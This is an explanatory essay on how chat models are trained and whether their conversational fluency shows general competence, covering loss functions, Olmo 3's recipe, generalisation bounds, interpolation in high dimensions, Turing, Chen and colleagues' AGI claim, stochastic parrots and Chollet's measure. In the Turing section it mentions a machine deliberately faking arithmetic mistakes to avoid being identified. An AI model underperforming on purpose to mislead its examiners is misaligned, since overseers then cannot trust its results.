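# How far language models generalise beyond their training examples, and whether good conversation shows broad competence

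## How chat models learn from examples, and what generalisation means

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text from the text before it. Chat models such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini began as predictors like this, and further training turned them into systems that answer questions, hold a conversation, write code and work through mathematics. They learned mostly from examples of text that people or other models had already written. When a chat model gives a good answer, it may have stored that answer or a near copy of it, which is memorisation, or it may be handling a case that was not among its training examples, which is generalisation. Researchers disagree about how much of each happens, and about whether fluent conversation is good evidence of competence at anything else.

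### From predicting text to passing checks

Training starts with next-token prediction. A token is a word or a fragment of one. At every position in a text the model assigns a probability to each token in its vocabulary, and the loss at that position is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that really came next. Averaged over a text of T tokens, the loss is

L = −(1/T) Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

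A probability of 0.9 on the true token gives a loss of 0.105, a probability of 0.5 gives 0.69, and 0.01 gives 4.6. The formula has no term for truth or usefulness. The training procedure then adjusts the network's weights slightly to lower the average loss, and repeats this an enormous number of times. Lambert (2025) explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that minimising this kind of loss is the same as maximising the likelihood of the training text.

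Few developers publish their full training recipe. The Allen Institute for AI does, and *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents its Olmo 3 models stage by stage. Pretraining used up to 5.9 trillion tokens, largely text crawled from the web, along with academic PDFs. The team then trained on a further 100 billion tokens of more carefully chosen text, in which they deliberately included sample instructions and worked reasoning. This training produces the base model, so a modern base model has already been trained on plenty of text that looks like a chat model's output.

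A base model does not behave like a chat model. In Lambert's example, Llama 3.1 405B Base, a base model from Meta, is given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It continues with George W. Bush, then moves on to the governor of Florida, online gambling law and which day of the week 2009 began on. Tülu 3 405B, a chat model, answers the same prompt in two sentences and stops.

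The first step in turning a base model into a chat model is fine-tuning on sample dialogues, using the same next-token loss as in pretraining. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) describes a recipe for the earlier OLMo 2 in which only the assistant's tokens count towards this loss, so the model learns to produce answers but isn't trained to predict questions. Other language models often write the examples used at this stage. The reasoning version of Olmo 3 trained on about 2.27 million examples, with worked answers written by other models, chiefly QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1, sometimes as many as sixteen for a single prompt.

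The next stage is training on human preferences, where each example is two answers to one prompt, with a label for the better one. In the classic version, people supply the labels, and a separate network, the reward model, learns to give each answer a score r so that the probability of preferring A to B is 1/(1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))). The chat model then generates its own answers, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring ones more likely. Direct preference optimisation, a popular shortcut, skips the reward model and trains the chat model directly on the pairs. In Lambert's account, the important change is that training now treats the whole response as the unit and also teaches the model which responses to avoid.

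The preferences used to train chat models no longer always come from people. For Olmo 3's reasoning models, the preferred answers came from Qwen 3 32B and the rejected ones from the much smaller Qwen 3 0.6B, on the assumption that the bigger model reasons better. Ettinger and colleagues chose this method because their model got worse when they continued fine-tuning it to imitate Qwen 3 32B's answers. Using such answers as the preferred half of a pair mostly improved it. Olmo 3's 32B model rose from 66.2 to 70.7 per cent on AIME 2025, a school mathematics competition, though it lost three points on a test of following instructions. The researchers took this as a sign that learning by imitation was close to saturation. The result comes from one recipe with one teacher, but it is a rare direct observation of imitation no longer helping while another use of the same text still did.

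The last stage is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced under that name. The model writes several attempts at a problem, and a program checks each one and returns a reward. The update then makes the tokens of above-average attempts more probable and those of below-average attempts less probable. Suppose two of eight attempts are right. The mean reward is 0.25, so each correct attempt gets a weight of +0.75 and each wrong one gets −0.25. If all eight fail, every weight is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. The method can therefore reinforce a correct answer only if the model produces one at least occasionally, and the Olmo team discards groups in which every attempt fails because they teach the model nothing.

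The method of checking depends on the task. For mathematics, Olmo 3's verifier uses symbolic algebra software to compare the final answer with a reference answer. For code, it runs tests. About a fifth of the roughly 105,000 prompts are general chat, where another language model grades the response, so these are verifiable only in a loose sense. Developers combine this stage with fine-tuning on long worked answers to make reasoning models, which are chat models that write out extended working before they answer. Olmo's attempts averaged more than 10,000 tokens. At first, this stage used little compute compared with pretraining. Lambert puts the reinforcement learning for DeepSeek R1, the model that made the method famous, at 147,000 GPU-hours, against 2.8 million for pretraining its base model. He adds that reinforcement learning's share has grown a lot since.

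| Stage | Data for Olmo 3's reasoning models | What training favours |
|---|---|---|
| Next-token prediction | Up to 5.9 trillion tokens, then 100 billion chosen ones | Matching the next token of a given text |
| Fine-tuning on dialogues | About 2.27 million examples | Matching the next token of a given answer |
| Preference training | 200,000 pairs of answers | Rating one given answer above another |
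| Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards | About 105,000 prompts | Producing an attempt that passes a check |

Next-token prediction and dialogue fine-tuning have what can be called an example-driven objective, which scores the model on how well it reproduces a given text. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards scores the outcome, and the model may reach the answer by any route. Preference training falls somewhere between. With fixed pairs of answers, it still relies on given texts. With a reward model, the chat model writes its own answers, but the network that judges them learned from examples. Verma's practitioner's handbook, *What Broke & Why* (2026), draws the line here, between a learned judge and a program. Researchers still dispute how much reward-based training adds to what the base model could already do.

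### Three distances

"Does it generalise?" is too coarse a question, because new cases can be new to very different degrees.

The new inputs closest to a model's training examples are new cases of the same kind. For example, a model trained on many sums of two-digit numbers might be given a pair that was not in its training data, or a model trained on thousands of restaurant reviews might be asked whether a new one is favourable.

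A model generalises further when it combines known parts in new ways, such as by writing a limerick that explains inheritance tax. The training text contains limericks and explanations of inheritance tax, but perhaps nothing that is both. Much of what impresses people in conversation is this kind of combination. It may be less original than it seems, which is hard to check because nobody has read all the training data.

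New kinds of task are furthest from the training examples. The model must work out what the task involves as well as do it, such as when it plays a game with newly invented rules or writes a proof in a field with no literature.

The boundary between a new combination of known parts and a new task depends on how one describes the case. Adding three-digit numbers is a new combination for somebody who thinks in digits and carries, but a new task for a system that has treated each two-digit number as a single symbol, not as a pair of digits.

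### Two ways to get the same sums right

There are 90 two-digit numbers, from 10 to 99, which make 8,100 ordered pairs. Suppose a model trains on the sums of 2,700 randomly chosen pairs until its training loss is zero, meaning it gets every one right with full confidence. What has it learned?

A model trained to add two-digit numbers on 2,700 of the 8,100 possible pairs may have learned a lookup table, with a default guess for any pair not in it. The best default is 109, the most common sum, which is right for 90 of the 8,100 pairs. The table would then get around 60 of the 5,400 pairs outside the training set right. It would get no three-digit pairs right, because their smallest sum is 200. Alternatively, the model may have learned to add, in which case it would get all 5,400 pairs right and the three-digit pairs too. The training loss can't distinguish the two possibilities. It is exactly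 zero for both, because it is measured only on the 2,700 training pairs, where they give the same answers.

Many other candidates fit the training pairs equally well. A table that also ignores order, so that 57 + 34 follows from 34 + 57, would get roughly another 1,780 of the unseen pairs right without using any other fact about addition. A more troublesome candidate is a rule that adds correctly but uses only the last two digits of each number. It gets all the training pairs and the other 5,400 right, so an examiner who tested only held-out two-digit pairs would conclude that it had learned to add, even though it gets every sum of two three-digit numbers wrong.

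Something other than the loss must therefore determine which rule a network learns, such as its architecture, the way training searches for rules, or the order in which it finds them. Which rule trained networks actually learn is a difficult empirical question.

Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, built a language-model version of this predicament. They trained a small network on strings made of some number of a's followed by the same number of b's. These strings obey two rules, that the counts match and that no a comes after a b. The researchers then gave the network openings that already broke the ordering rule, such as "abaa", and checked whether it would still finish them with equal counts. Training did not constrain this, because such openings never occur in the training distribution. Averaged over twenty runs, the network kept the counts equal 43.7 per cent of the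 time, compared with zero for an untrained network. Two further networks, one given extra training on misleading examples and one on helpful examples, reached the same minimal loss on ordinary test strings but behaved very differently on the rule-breaking openings.

### What the theory guarantees

Statistical learning theory does offer a guarantee, and it is a real one. Suppose the training cases are independent random draws from some distribution and the test cases come from that same distribution. Then a rule's error on the training set is a sample estimate of its error on new cases, in the way that a poll estimates a vote. If the learner picks from M candidate rules after seeing n examples, then with probability at least 1 − δ the two error rates differ, for every candidate at once, by no more than

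√[(ln M + ln(2/δ)) / 2n]

If a rule chosen from 1,000 candidates is right on all 2,700 training pairs, we can be 95 per cent confident that it is wrong on at most about 4.4 per cent of all 8,100 pairs.

The bound depends heavily on the number of candidates. If the learner can choose any assignment of the 179 possible sums to the 8,100 pairs, which includes every lookup table, the bound rises to about 2.8. Error rates cannot exceed 1, so this bound excludes nothing. This is the classical argument that we should not expect a learner able to memorise anything to generalise.

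*Memorization vs. generalization in deep learning*, an essay on the history of the subject, recounts how Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues showed that successful image classifiers could also learn entirely random labels for the ImageNet photographs. The networks could therefore represent about as wide a range of rules as lookup tables, yet they generalised well when trained on the true labels. The mathematical bounds on generalisation were correct but far too loose to explain this, and most explanations since have relied on some built-in preference for simpler or more widely shared patterns. The essay also points out that a model can both store individual cases and learn general rules. For example, it may work best if it stores the penguin as an exception and leaves its general rule about birds unchanged. Finding that a language model has memorised some passages word for word therefore does not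 show that it has learned nothing else.

This guarantee holds only while test cases come from the same distribution as the training cases, because it relies on the training set being a fair sample of the test cases. When new cases are out of distribution, meaning they come from a different one, the training error rate carries no information about the error rate on them without some further assumption. For example, the rule that reads only the last two digits makes no errors in training or on any two-digit pair, but it gets every three-digit number wrong, and more two-digit examples would not help.

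This is a serious limit for a chat model. Its training distribution is roughly whatever text its developers collected, and it is rarely obvious whether a user's question belongs to that distribution. Even a test question thought to be new may already be in the training data.

### "It only interpolates"

People often play down what neural networks do by calling it interpolation, meaning that the networks fill in between the examples they have seen and cannot go beyond them. The difference between filling in and going beyond is clear enough in one or two dimensions. If we plot each addition problem as a point, with the first number on the horizontal axis and the second on the vertical, the 2,700 training pairs are scattered over a square. Nearly every unseen two-digit pair lies among them, while three-digit pairs lie outside.

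By the standard definition, a point lies among the training points if it is inside their convex hull, which is the set of all weighted averages of those points, with non-negative weights that sum to one. For points on a flat page, the hull is the region inside a rubber band stretched around them. Interpolation is prediction inside the hull, and extrapolation is prediction outside it.

*Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun, 2021) applies this definition and finds that, in high dimensions, almost every new point counts as extrapolation. A point is outside the hull if there is even one direction in which it is more extreme than every training point, and with hundreds of dimensions a new point nearly always is. The paper cites a theorem by Bárány and Füredi for points drawn uniformly from a ball in d dimensions. It shows that, as d grows,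 a new point almost surely falls outside the hull unless the number of training points exceeds 2^(d/2)/d. As a rough guide, that threshold is about eleven trillion points at 100 dimensions and a 28-digit number at 200.

Real data behave much the same way. Balestriero and colleagues ran photographs through a trained image network, kept only some of the 512 numbers the network uses to represent each picture, and counted how many test images fell inside the hull of the training images. For CIFAR, a collection of small photographs, 92 per cent fell inside with 10 numbers, 21 per cent with 20, and none with 30. *Deep Learning Generalization and the Convex Hull of Training Sets* had likewise found most test images well outside the hull, and *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) had noted that generalising from high-dimensional data requires extrapolation even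 when the test cases come from the training distribution.

Taken literally, "it only interpolates" is false of nearly every successful network, because new inputs almost always fall outside the convex hull of the training examples. But by this definition a network extrapolates even when it classifies an ordinary photograph of a cat, so extrapolation alone is not remarkable. Balestriero and colleagues concluded only that lying inside or outside the hull is a poor indicator of how well a model will perform, and that the field needs a better geometrical definition of interpolation and extrapolation.

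In *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, Bonnasse-Gahot (2022) trained small image classifiers and compressed the activity of their last hidden layer from 128 numbers per image to far fewer. Four or eight numbers were enough to preserve accuracy, and with so few, almost all the test images lay inside the convex hull of the training images, so the networks were interpolating in that space. With sixteen numbers, about half the test images fell inside the hull, so he could compare them with those outside. Images inside were not reliably more likely to be classified correctly, but distance to the nearest training example predicted correct answers in nearly all of his setups.

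The complaint that a model only interpolates should mean that its accuracy depends on how close a case is to stored examples, and falls as the distance grows. The lookup table for sums is an extreme example, whereas the addition rule is equally accurate near the training pairs and far from them. The claim can be tested if whoever makes it also says how to measure distance. Measuring distance is manageable for small pictures of handwritten digits but much harder for two requests in English, and neither side of the 2021–22 exchange tested a language model.

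### Two questions

Asking how far a chat model's skills generalise means asking how it behaves at each of the three distances. Researchers can study this by controlling what goes into the training data and testing the model on what they left out, without holding a conversation with it.

How strongly an impressive conversation suggests that a model can audit a set of accounts or find the flaw in a proof depends on what the model was trained on, as well as how far it generalises. The conversation might be strong evidence even if the model generalises little, as long as its examples covered accounting and proofs as thoroughly as chat. A model that generalises widely could still chat well without being good at proofs, if training for pleasant conversation has little to do with training for proofs. In the scores that Ettinger and colleagues collected for comparison, two models of the same size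 ranked in opposite order on chat and mathematics. Qwen 2.5 32B scored 81.9 on AlpacaEval 2, an automated contest between chat answers, and 13.4 on AIME 2025, a mathematics test. The other model, distilled from DeepSeek R1, scored 26.2 on AlpacaEval 2 and 56.3 on AIME 2025.

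## The case that conversation and breadth show general competence

There is a serious argument that good conversation is evidence of competence at other tasks, and much of it predates language models. Conversation looks like poor evidence, however, when two models of the same size rank in opposite order on chat and on mathematics.

### Why Turing chose conversation

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), Turing dismissed the question "Can machines think?" as too meaningless to discuss and replaced it with a game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with two hidden players, a person and a machine, and has to work out which is which. Turing expected that in about fifty years machines would play so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of being right after five minutes of questioning.

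Because the conversation is typed, the machine is not penalised for lacking a face or a voice. More importantly, the interrogator may raise any subject. Turing thought question and answer "suitable for introducing almost any one of the fields of human endeavour". His sample exchange moves from a request for a sonnet on the Forth Bridge to a sum, 34,957 plus 70,764, and then to a chess endgame. The player declines the sonnet, thinks about the sum for thirty seconds and gets it wrong by 100. The error may be deliberate, since Turing explains later that a machine playing well would fake mistakes in arithmetic to avoid being identified.

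The interrogator can also ask follow-up questions. Turing compared the game to a viva voce, an oral examination that shows whether a candidate understands something or has learnt it "parrot fashion". In his example, the candidate has written a sonnet that begins by comparing someone to a summer's day. The examiner asks whether "a spring day" would do as well, and the candidate answers that it wouldn't scan. The examiner suggests "a winter's day", which would scan, but the candidate says nobody wants to be compared to one. When the examiner points out that Christmas is a winter's day, the candidate replies that the phrase means a typical winter's day. Someone who had memorised only the sonnet would fail at the first question, and also memorising a page of notes on it would help them last a little longer.

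Some rough arithmetic supports Turing here. If a question has twenty words, with only ten sensible choices for each, there are 10²⁰ possible questions and 10⁶⁰ possible sequences of three. Olmo 3's pretraining text was about 6 × 10¹² tokens long. No machine can store a reply to every conversation, so one that answers freely chosen questions well must be generalising somehow. But many of those questions are rewordings of each other, and a machine that was good at recombining stored pieces could answer many of them well. A hard viva therefore excludes pure memorisation, but it doesn't show whether the candidate could cope with a new kind of task.

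Turing's argument requires the conversation to be a hard viva (oral examination). Rapaport (2026), in *Has AI Succeeded?*, borrows the philosopher Daniel Dennett's distinction between friendly conversation and aggressive probing. Ordinary users of a chat model mostly have friendly conversations, in which they accept a plausible answer and move on, so Turing's argument gives little support to the judgements they form that way.

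### Lovelace's objection

In 1842 Ada Lovelace wrote that the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed but never finished, had "no pretensions to originate anything" and could do only what people knew how to order it to do. Turing thought the evidence she had gave her no reason to claim more for it. He also argued that, with enough storage and speed, the Engine could have imitated any other digital computer, including one that did originate things, if such a machine is possible.

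Turing answered the version of the objection that says machines never do anything "really new" by asking who could be certain that their own original work had not grown from a seed planted by teaching. He also said that machines often surprised him. He argued that people who think machines can't surprise us assume that anyone who knows a fact immediately knows everything that follows from it. This assumption is false, and working out consequences is a real achievement.

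Turing's best reply comes later in the paper, when he proposes building a simple "child machine" and teaching it. Its teacher will often be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside", so it makes little sense to say the teacher ordered its behaviour. This fits chat models well, because nobody wrote their instructions for producing a limerick about inheritance tax. But a modern Lovelace would object instead that the machine can do only what its examples show. Turing's remark about the planted seed is the only reply that still helps, and it shows only that the same might be true of people.

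### From "Sparks" to a claim of human-level intelligence

"Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence" (2023), by Sébastien Bubeck and colleagues at Microsoft, who had early access to GPT-4, was the first prominent attempt to make this case for a chat model. According to *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), they argued that GPT-4's success on novel tasks in mathematics, coding, medicine and law showed a form of general intelligence. *Generative AI vs. AGI* (2023) recounts that other researchers loudly disagreed. François Chollet had already made the main counter-argument in 2019. He argued that a benchmark measures skill, and that a developer can produce skill with enough training data without giving the system any general capacity to reason.

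In a *Nature* comment, *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) make the bolder claim that current models already have general intelligence by reasonable standards. They start from a common informal definition of general intelligence, a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can, and assume that humans qualify. A pocket calculator doesn't qualify, however good it is at arithmetic. They accept that any exact threshold between a calculator and a human would be arbitrary, so they look for sufficient breadth, meaning ability across areas such as mathematics, language, science, practical reasoning and creative work, and sufficient depth, meaning strong performance within each area.

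They then remove four demands that they consider unfair:

- perfection, since human experts make mistakes
- mastery of every task, since no individual has it
- resemblance to a human mind, since brains are only one way to build an intelligent system
- superintelligence, since no human has that either

Chen and colleagues sort the evidence for general competence into three levels. Erika Johnson, writing for the University of California, describes the lowest as basic literacy and adequate conversation, the level of a Turing test. She notes that GPT-4.5 passed for human 73 per cent of the time in one such test in 2025. The expert level requires gold-medal results in olympiads, PhD-level problem solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning. The superhuman level requires revolutionary scientific discoveries, which very few people ever make. Chen and colleagues conclude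 that the best models have reached the first two levels.

The last step is an inference to the best explanation, which means accepting the hypothesis that would best account for what we see. We judge whether other people understand something without examining their brains. If a stranger explains a tax rule, finds the bug in a program and then spots the weak step in a proof, we credit her with general ability, because a separate trick for each task would be a less plausible explanation. No single success is decisive, but each makes general ability more likely. Chen and colleagues ask us to treat machines the same way, and point out that we credit people with general intelligence on much less evidence.

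The inference to general competence can also hold despite some failures. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) gives the example of models that stumble over the letters in "strawberry". The model receives the word as a few multi-letter tokens, so its mistake is closer to poor eyesight than to poor reasoning. A failure counts against general ability, and a success counts for it, only if nothing else explains the result equally well. A person who can do the same range of tasks probably did not practise each one on millions of worked examples. Developers deliberately train chat models on mathematics, code and conversation, so the models' broad performance may partly reflect practice in each area rather than general ability.

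Chen and colleagues put conversation at the bottom of their scale. A model that chats well but does badly at mathematics isn't a problem for their argument, because they would judge its mathematics separately. But this means their argument depends mostly on breadth and expert performance, and rather little on conversation.

Their definition has also drawn criticism. Commenting on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, Daniel Story observes that they define general intelligence by what humans can do, then call it anthropocentric bias when critics ask for tasks that involve moving and acting. The complaint is fair, and it limits what "general" can cover, because success at text tasks is not evidence of success at other tasks humans can do. Another philosopher, commenting on Leiter Reports' *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* (2026), thinks the comparison unfairly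 favours the machines, since no human has their memory or computing power. He likens it to firing a projectile from a huge cannon, comparing its path with a bird's, and claiming to have achieved flight.

### Parrots and world models

Chen and colleagues respond to many objections, two of which concern generalisation. The first, a version of Lovelace's objection, is that language models are "stochastic parrots" that recombine patterns from their training text and so must fail on truly new problems. Chen and colleagues answer that current models solve new mathematical problems and that training on code improves reasoning in other subjects. They also consider it unfair to demand discoveries on the scale of relativity. If these results hold up, they refute the claim that models *must* fail on anything new, but they don't show how often models succeed.

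The other objection is that language models have no world model, meaning no internal representation of how things work outside text. Chen and colleagues reply that having a world model requires only the ability to predict what would happen if circumstances were different. A language model that can explain what happens to a full cup when somebody tilts the table would meet this requirement. This definition usefully makes the dispute testable. But plenty of text describes spilt drinks, so correct answers about cups could come from stored descriptions. The test becomes informative when the question is about an arrangement that nobody has described in writing.

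Critics often reply that correct behaviour isn't understanding. Salvaggio (2026), in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, traces the *Nature* comment's conclusion to functionalism, the theory that something is a mental state because of the role it plays, not the material it is made of. Chen and colleagues may well need that premise for their claim about intelligence. Someone who only wants to know whether a chat model can do the accounts doesn't need it, because that is a question about performance.

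### The argument from prediction

Breadth and conversation are evidence from how a model behaves. A separate argument is that training a model to predict text should itself produce general competence.

Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist of OpenAI, told the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel in March 2023 that predicting the next token well means "you understand the underlying reality that led to the creation of that token". He argued that text has statistical patterns because people have thoughts, feelings and ideas, and because the world they write about is a certain way, so a predictor has to capture what produces those patterns in order to compress them. Geoffrey Hinton made the same case against the phrase "glorified autocomplete": "If you want to be really good, you have to understand what's being said." A statistician quotes the remark in *I disagree with Geoff Hinton regarding “glorified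 autocomplete”* (2023).

There is solid mathematics behind this. Averaged over the whole distribution of text, the next-token loss splits into two parts:

L = H + D

H is the entropy of the text, the uncertainty that remains even for someone who knows the true probabilities. Training cannot change it. D, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the model's probabilities are from the true ones. It is never negative and is zero only when the model's probabilities match the true ones in every context that occurs. A perfect predictor of mathematics papers would therefore have to continue valid proofs as mathematicians do, with whatever abilities that requires.

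Suppose each digit in the answer to Turing's sum is one token, and a model knows only that the answer has six digits and begins with 1. Guessing the other five digits gives it a loss of 5 × ln 10, or about 11.5, while a model that can add has a loss of zero. There are 8.1 billion ordered pairs of five-digit numbers, far too many to meet in training, so a general method has a large advantage over a table of memorised answers. Text is also convenient to learn from. *Language and Thought* (2025) compares it with video, where a predictor faces vastly more possibilities for the next frame, and argues that language makes inference manageable because it picks out what is relevant. The paper adds that only some next-token prediction counts as inference.

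The argument also assumes that training finds the general solution rather than simpler shortcuts. A rough estimate is usually enough to get the first three digits of Turing's sum, and adding the last digits of the two numbers gives the last digit of the answer. The model then has to guess the other two digits, which leaves a loss of about 4.6. These shortcuts remove 60 per cent of the avoidable loss, yet the model gets the whole answer right only one time in a hundred. Real training always stops before D reaches zero, so it can leave a model with shortcuts like these.

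People who make the argument from prediction can answer that when text is varied enough, a network of limited size has no room for all the shortcuts it would need. Each shortcut covers a narrow set of cases, so training should favour general rules, which cover more cases with the same capacity. This is plausible, but it is a hypothesis about what training does and needs to be tested.

An early finding counts against the simple version of the argument, which holds that predicting text as well as a person requires understanding it as well as a person. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) cites a 2022 finding that language models already beat people at predicting the next token of web text, and notes that such models might still be poor at planning. Few people believe that the models of 2022 understood text as well as people do. Much of their lead presumably came from spelling, phrasing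 and stock expressions, which people predict badly and which take little understanding to predict.

The statistician who quoted Hinton had a different doubt. He finds that he often does glorified autocomplete himself in research meetings, responding fluently without much thought. This suggests that a fluent answer is weak evidence of thinking at that moment, even when it comes from a person. But he is an expert, so his experience doesn't show that someone could become fluent without ever having understood the subject.

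Sutskever also took the argument further than the mathematics allows. When Patel suggested that a predictor could only match people, Sutskever replied that you could ask it what a person with far greater insight would do, and it might extrapolate from the ordinary people in its data. No such person wrote any of the training text, so D does not constrain the answer. Reizinger and colleagues' small networks all had the same minimal loss but still gave different outputs for openings that never occurred in training. Sutskever may be right about what large models do here, but the loss gives no reason to expect it. In November 2025 he told Patel that models generalise dramatically worse than people.

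### Does the mechanism already explain the behaviour?

Vannacci (2026), in *AI and the human mind*, a letter to *Nature*, rejects the comparison between machines and other people. He argues that we attribute intelligence to people because they are the source of the concept and we have no rival explanation of what they do. He thinks we do have a rival explanation for language models, because engineers built them and we know that they work by "statistical optimization of token prediction", which explains their behaviour without any appeal to understanding. To establish general intelligence, he would want evidence that this mechanism cannot fully account for what the system does.

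Chen and colleagues could reply that Vannacci has described how models are trained, which leaves open what they learn. Optimising token prediction can produce either a lookup table or a general method for addition. Saying that a model got a new sum right because it was optimised to predict tokens is about as informative as saying that a pupil got it right because she was taught for the exam. Grzankowski (2024), in *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors*, makes a related point with examples about baseball and baking. Next-token prediction produces the output in both, so it can't explain why the outputs differ. Leon Bergen, who wrote the *Nature* comment with three others, told Johnson that "we lack a detailed account of how their abilities emerged". Vannacci's description is also out of date for reasoning models, whose training goes beyond token prediction.

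A deeper problem with Vannacci's standard is that no machine could ever meet it. If a network carries out addition, its mechanism fully accounts for its sums, and it is still adding. The same would be true of a brain that neuroscientists had fully explained. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, call this kind of reasoning the Redescription Fallacy, in which a critic describes a system in low-level terms, such as statistics or linear algebra, and concludes that it can't have some mental capacity. They argue that what matters is whether those operations, suitably organised, carry out the same processes as a mind. Vannacci allows that artificial general intelligence is possible in principle, but it is hard to see how anyone could ever recognise it using his test.

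The philosopher Tim Maudlin makes a better version of the objection on Daily Nous. An inference to the best explanation should use everything we know, including where the behaviour came from. A quick glance is enough to identify fruit in a grocer's shop, but not for somebody who knows that a team has spent years making convincing imitations. Similarly, a good answer from an unaided human is stronger evidence than the same answer from a machine that engineers built to produce such answers. This objection doesn't depend on prejudice against machines, since a viva would also be weaker evidence if the candidate had read the transcripts of every previous viva. Chen and colleagues therefore have no quick reply to it.

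Maudlin goes on to argue that output alone could never establish intelligence, since a large enough lookup table could produce all the right answers without being intelligent. That may be true, but a complete table of correct audits would still be a competent auditor. The danger for anyone relying on a model is that it may work like an incomplete table that happens to cover the tests. *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, a reply to Chen and colleagues by Marcus, Walter Quattrociocchi and Valerio Capraro, accordingly denies that high benchmark scores, even across many tasks, are sufficient evidence of general intelligence.

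## The case that fluent breadth is statistical approximation

Critics of the claim that chat models have general intelligence mostly accept that the models write fluently on almost any subject and do well in hard exams. They argue that training on enough examples can produce this performance without the flexible ability we would expect in a person who did as well. If so, a chat model's breadth mainly reflects the breadth of its training text, and its good answers to familiar questions are weak evidence that it can answer unfamiliar ones.

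### Form without meaning

Bender, Gebru and colleagues gave this view its best-known slogan in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021). They were writing about models that came before ChatGPT, such as BERT and GPT-3. "Stochastic" means governed by chance. A stochastic parrot joins pieces of language from its training text according to how likely they are to go together, "without any reference to meaning".

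A parrot in this sense can produce a sentence that nobody has written before, but without any connection between the words and what they are about. Bender argues in her lecture slides that when two people talk, they build a shared picture of the world, and the words are only part of that. A language model trains on the words alone, so it has no access to their meaning, and readers supply any sense they find in its output. On this account, a good conversation is poor evidence of competence, because the human does all the understanding.

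In *Stochastic Parrots*, a later set of questions and answers, Bender stands by the phrase "stochastic parrot" as a description of large language models that generate text, but denies ever having said that "AI is a stochastic parrot". She has not softened her position since. Her *Media* page lists a March 2026 article with Alex Hanna whose Italian title means "Why ChatGPT seems intelligent without really being so".

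The slogan makes one claim about recombination and another about meaning, and the first is easier to check. In *The Mimicry Trap*, Gilestro notes that Llama 3.1 70B takes up about 140 gigabytes, while its training text probably came to between 4 and 15 terabytes. The model is 30 to 100 times smaller than the text, so it can't have stored all of it to stitch together. Gilestro acknowledges that it could still have stored many particular passages.

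The premise that models train only on words is also outdated. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards can depend on whether a model's code works, which is a fact about something other than text. It is less clear whether this gives the model any grasp of meaning.

### Skill that developers can buy

Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, uses chess to make a sceptical argument that needs no theory of meaning. In 1973 the psychologist and computer scientist Allen Newell observed that chess involves planning, perception and several kinds of learning, and researchers assumed that a machine would need such general abilities to play it well. But in 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov using methods that worked only for chess and similar board games. A machine can therefore play chess very well without the general abilities people use, and the same might be true of conversation.

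Chollet argues that developers can raise a system's skill by building in knowledge of the task or by supplying more examples. He imagines a lookup table that responds to each new situation with the stored answer for the most similar one. With unlimited examples, the table could master any video game, but it would never get better at handling situations unlike those it had stored. He thought the deep learning systems of 2019 were much like this. OpenAI Five learned the game Dota 2 from 45,000 years of play and beat top human players. Within days of the public getting to play it, people who were not champions found reliable ways to beat it.

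He therefore defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. In outline, each task contributes

skill × generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience)

to a system's score. The full formula averages this over the courses of training the system might have, weights it by how much we value the task, and then averages over a chosen range of tasks. The terms have specific meanings:

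- Skill is the level of performance the system reaches on the task.
- Generalisation difficulty runs from 0 to 1. Take the shortest program that performs perfectly in training, and ask how much more information it would take to turn it into one that does well in the test. The difficulty is that amount as a fraction of the length of the shortest program that does well in the test.
- Priors are the fraction of the solution that the system already had before training.
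- Experience is the relevant new information that training offered, and it counts again any information that a slow learner failed to absorb.

Suppose two systems reach a skill of 1 on a task with a difficulty of 0.5, and each begins with priors of 0.1. The first needs experience of 0.4, so it scores 0.5/(0.1 + 0.4), or 1. The second needs experience of 2.4, so it scores 0.5/(0.1 + 2.4), or 0.2. Under the formula, the first system is five times as intelligent as the second, even though they are equally skilled at the task.

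Generalisation difficulty is the least intuitive term. In Chollet's example, a system learns that the point −0.75 on a line is "false" and 0.15 is "true". The shortest rule that fits is "greater than zero", but it gets the test point wrong, because −0.1 is also "true". A longer program that copies the label of the nearest known point gets it right. For addition, by contrast, the shortest program that fits 2,700 sums of two-digit numbers is presumably addition itself, which also works for all other sums, so the difficulty is zero. A network that discovered addition from those examples would score nothing for it, although most researchers would call that generalisation. Nor can anyone calculate the scores exactly, because there is no general method for finding the shortest program that does a job.

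Chat models can score well on this measure. A model finishes its main training before a user gives it a new task, so the relevant parts of its training text count as priors in the formula, but irrelevant knowledge hardly lowers the score. A model that had read about tax and gardening, then quickly learned a newly invented game, would score well. However, it is hard to find out how much of what a model has read was relevant to the task.

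Chollet doesn't claim that his definition of intelligence is the only correct one. *On a measure of intelligence*, a 2024 dialogue about his proposal, takes a sensible middle position, doubting that intelligence is only efficient learning but accepting that efficient learning is a sign of it. Chollet agrees that skill is the right thing to measure if all you want is a chess machine. Someone who needs accounts done could reasonably take the same view, as long as the accounts stay routine.

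Chollet later co-founded ARC Prize, which runs puzzle tests based on these ideas. In October 2026, *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet* (Afifi-Sabet, 2026) repeated his older remark that OpenAI "basically set back progress to AGI by five to 10 years", presenting it as a criticism of the industry's focus on language models. The remark is a complaint about where research effort went and adds no evidence about what current models can do.

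### The same answer by another route

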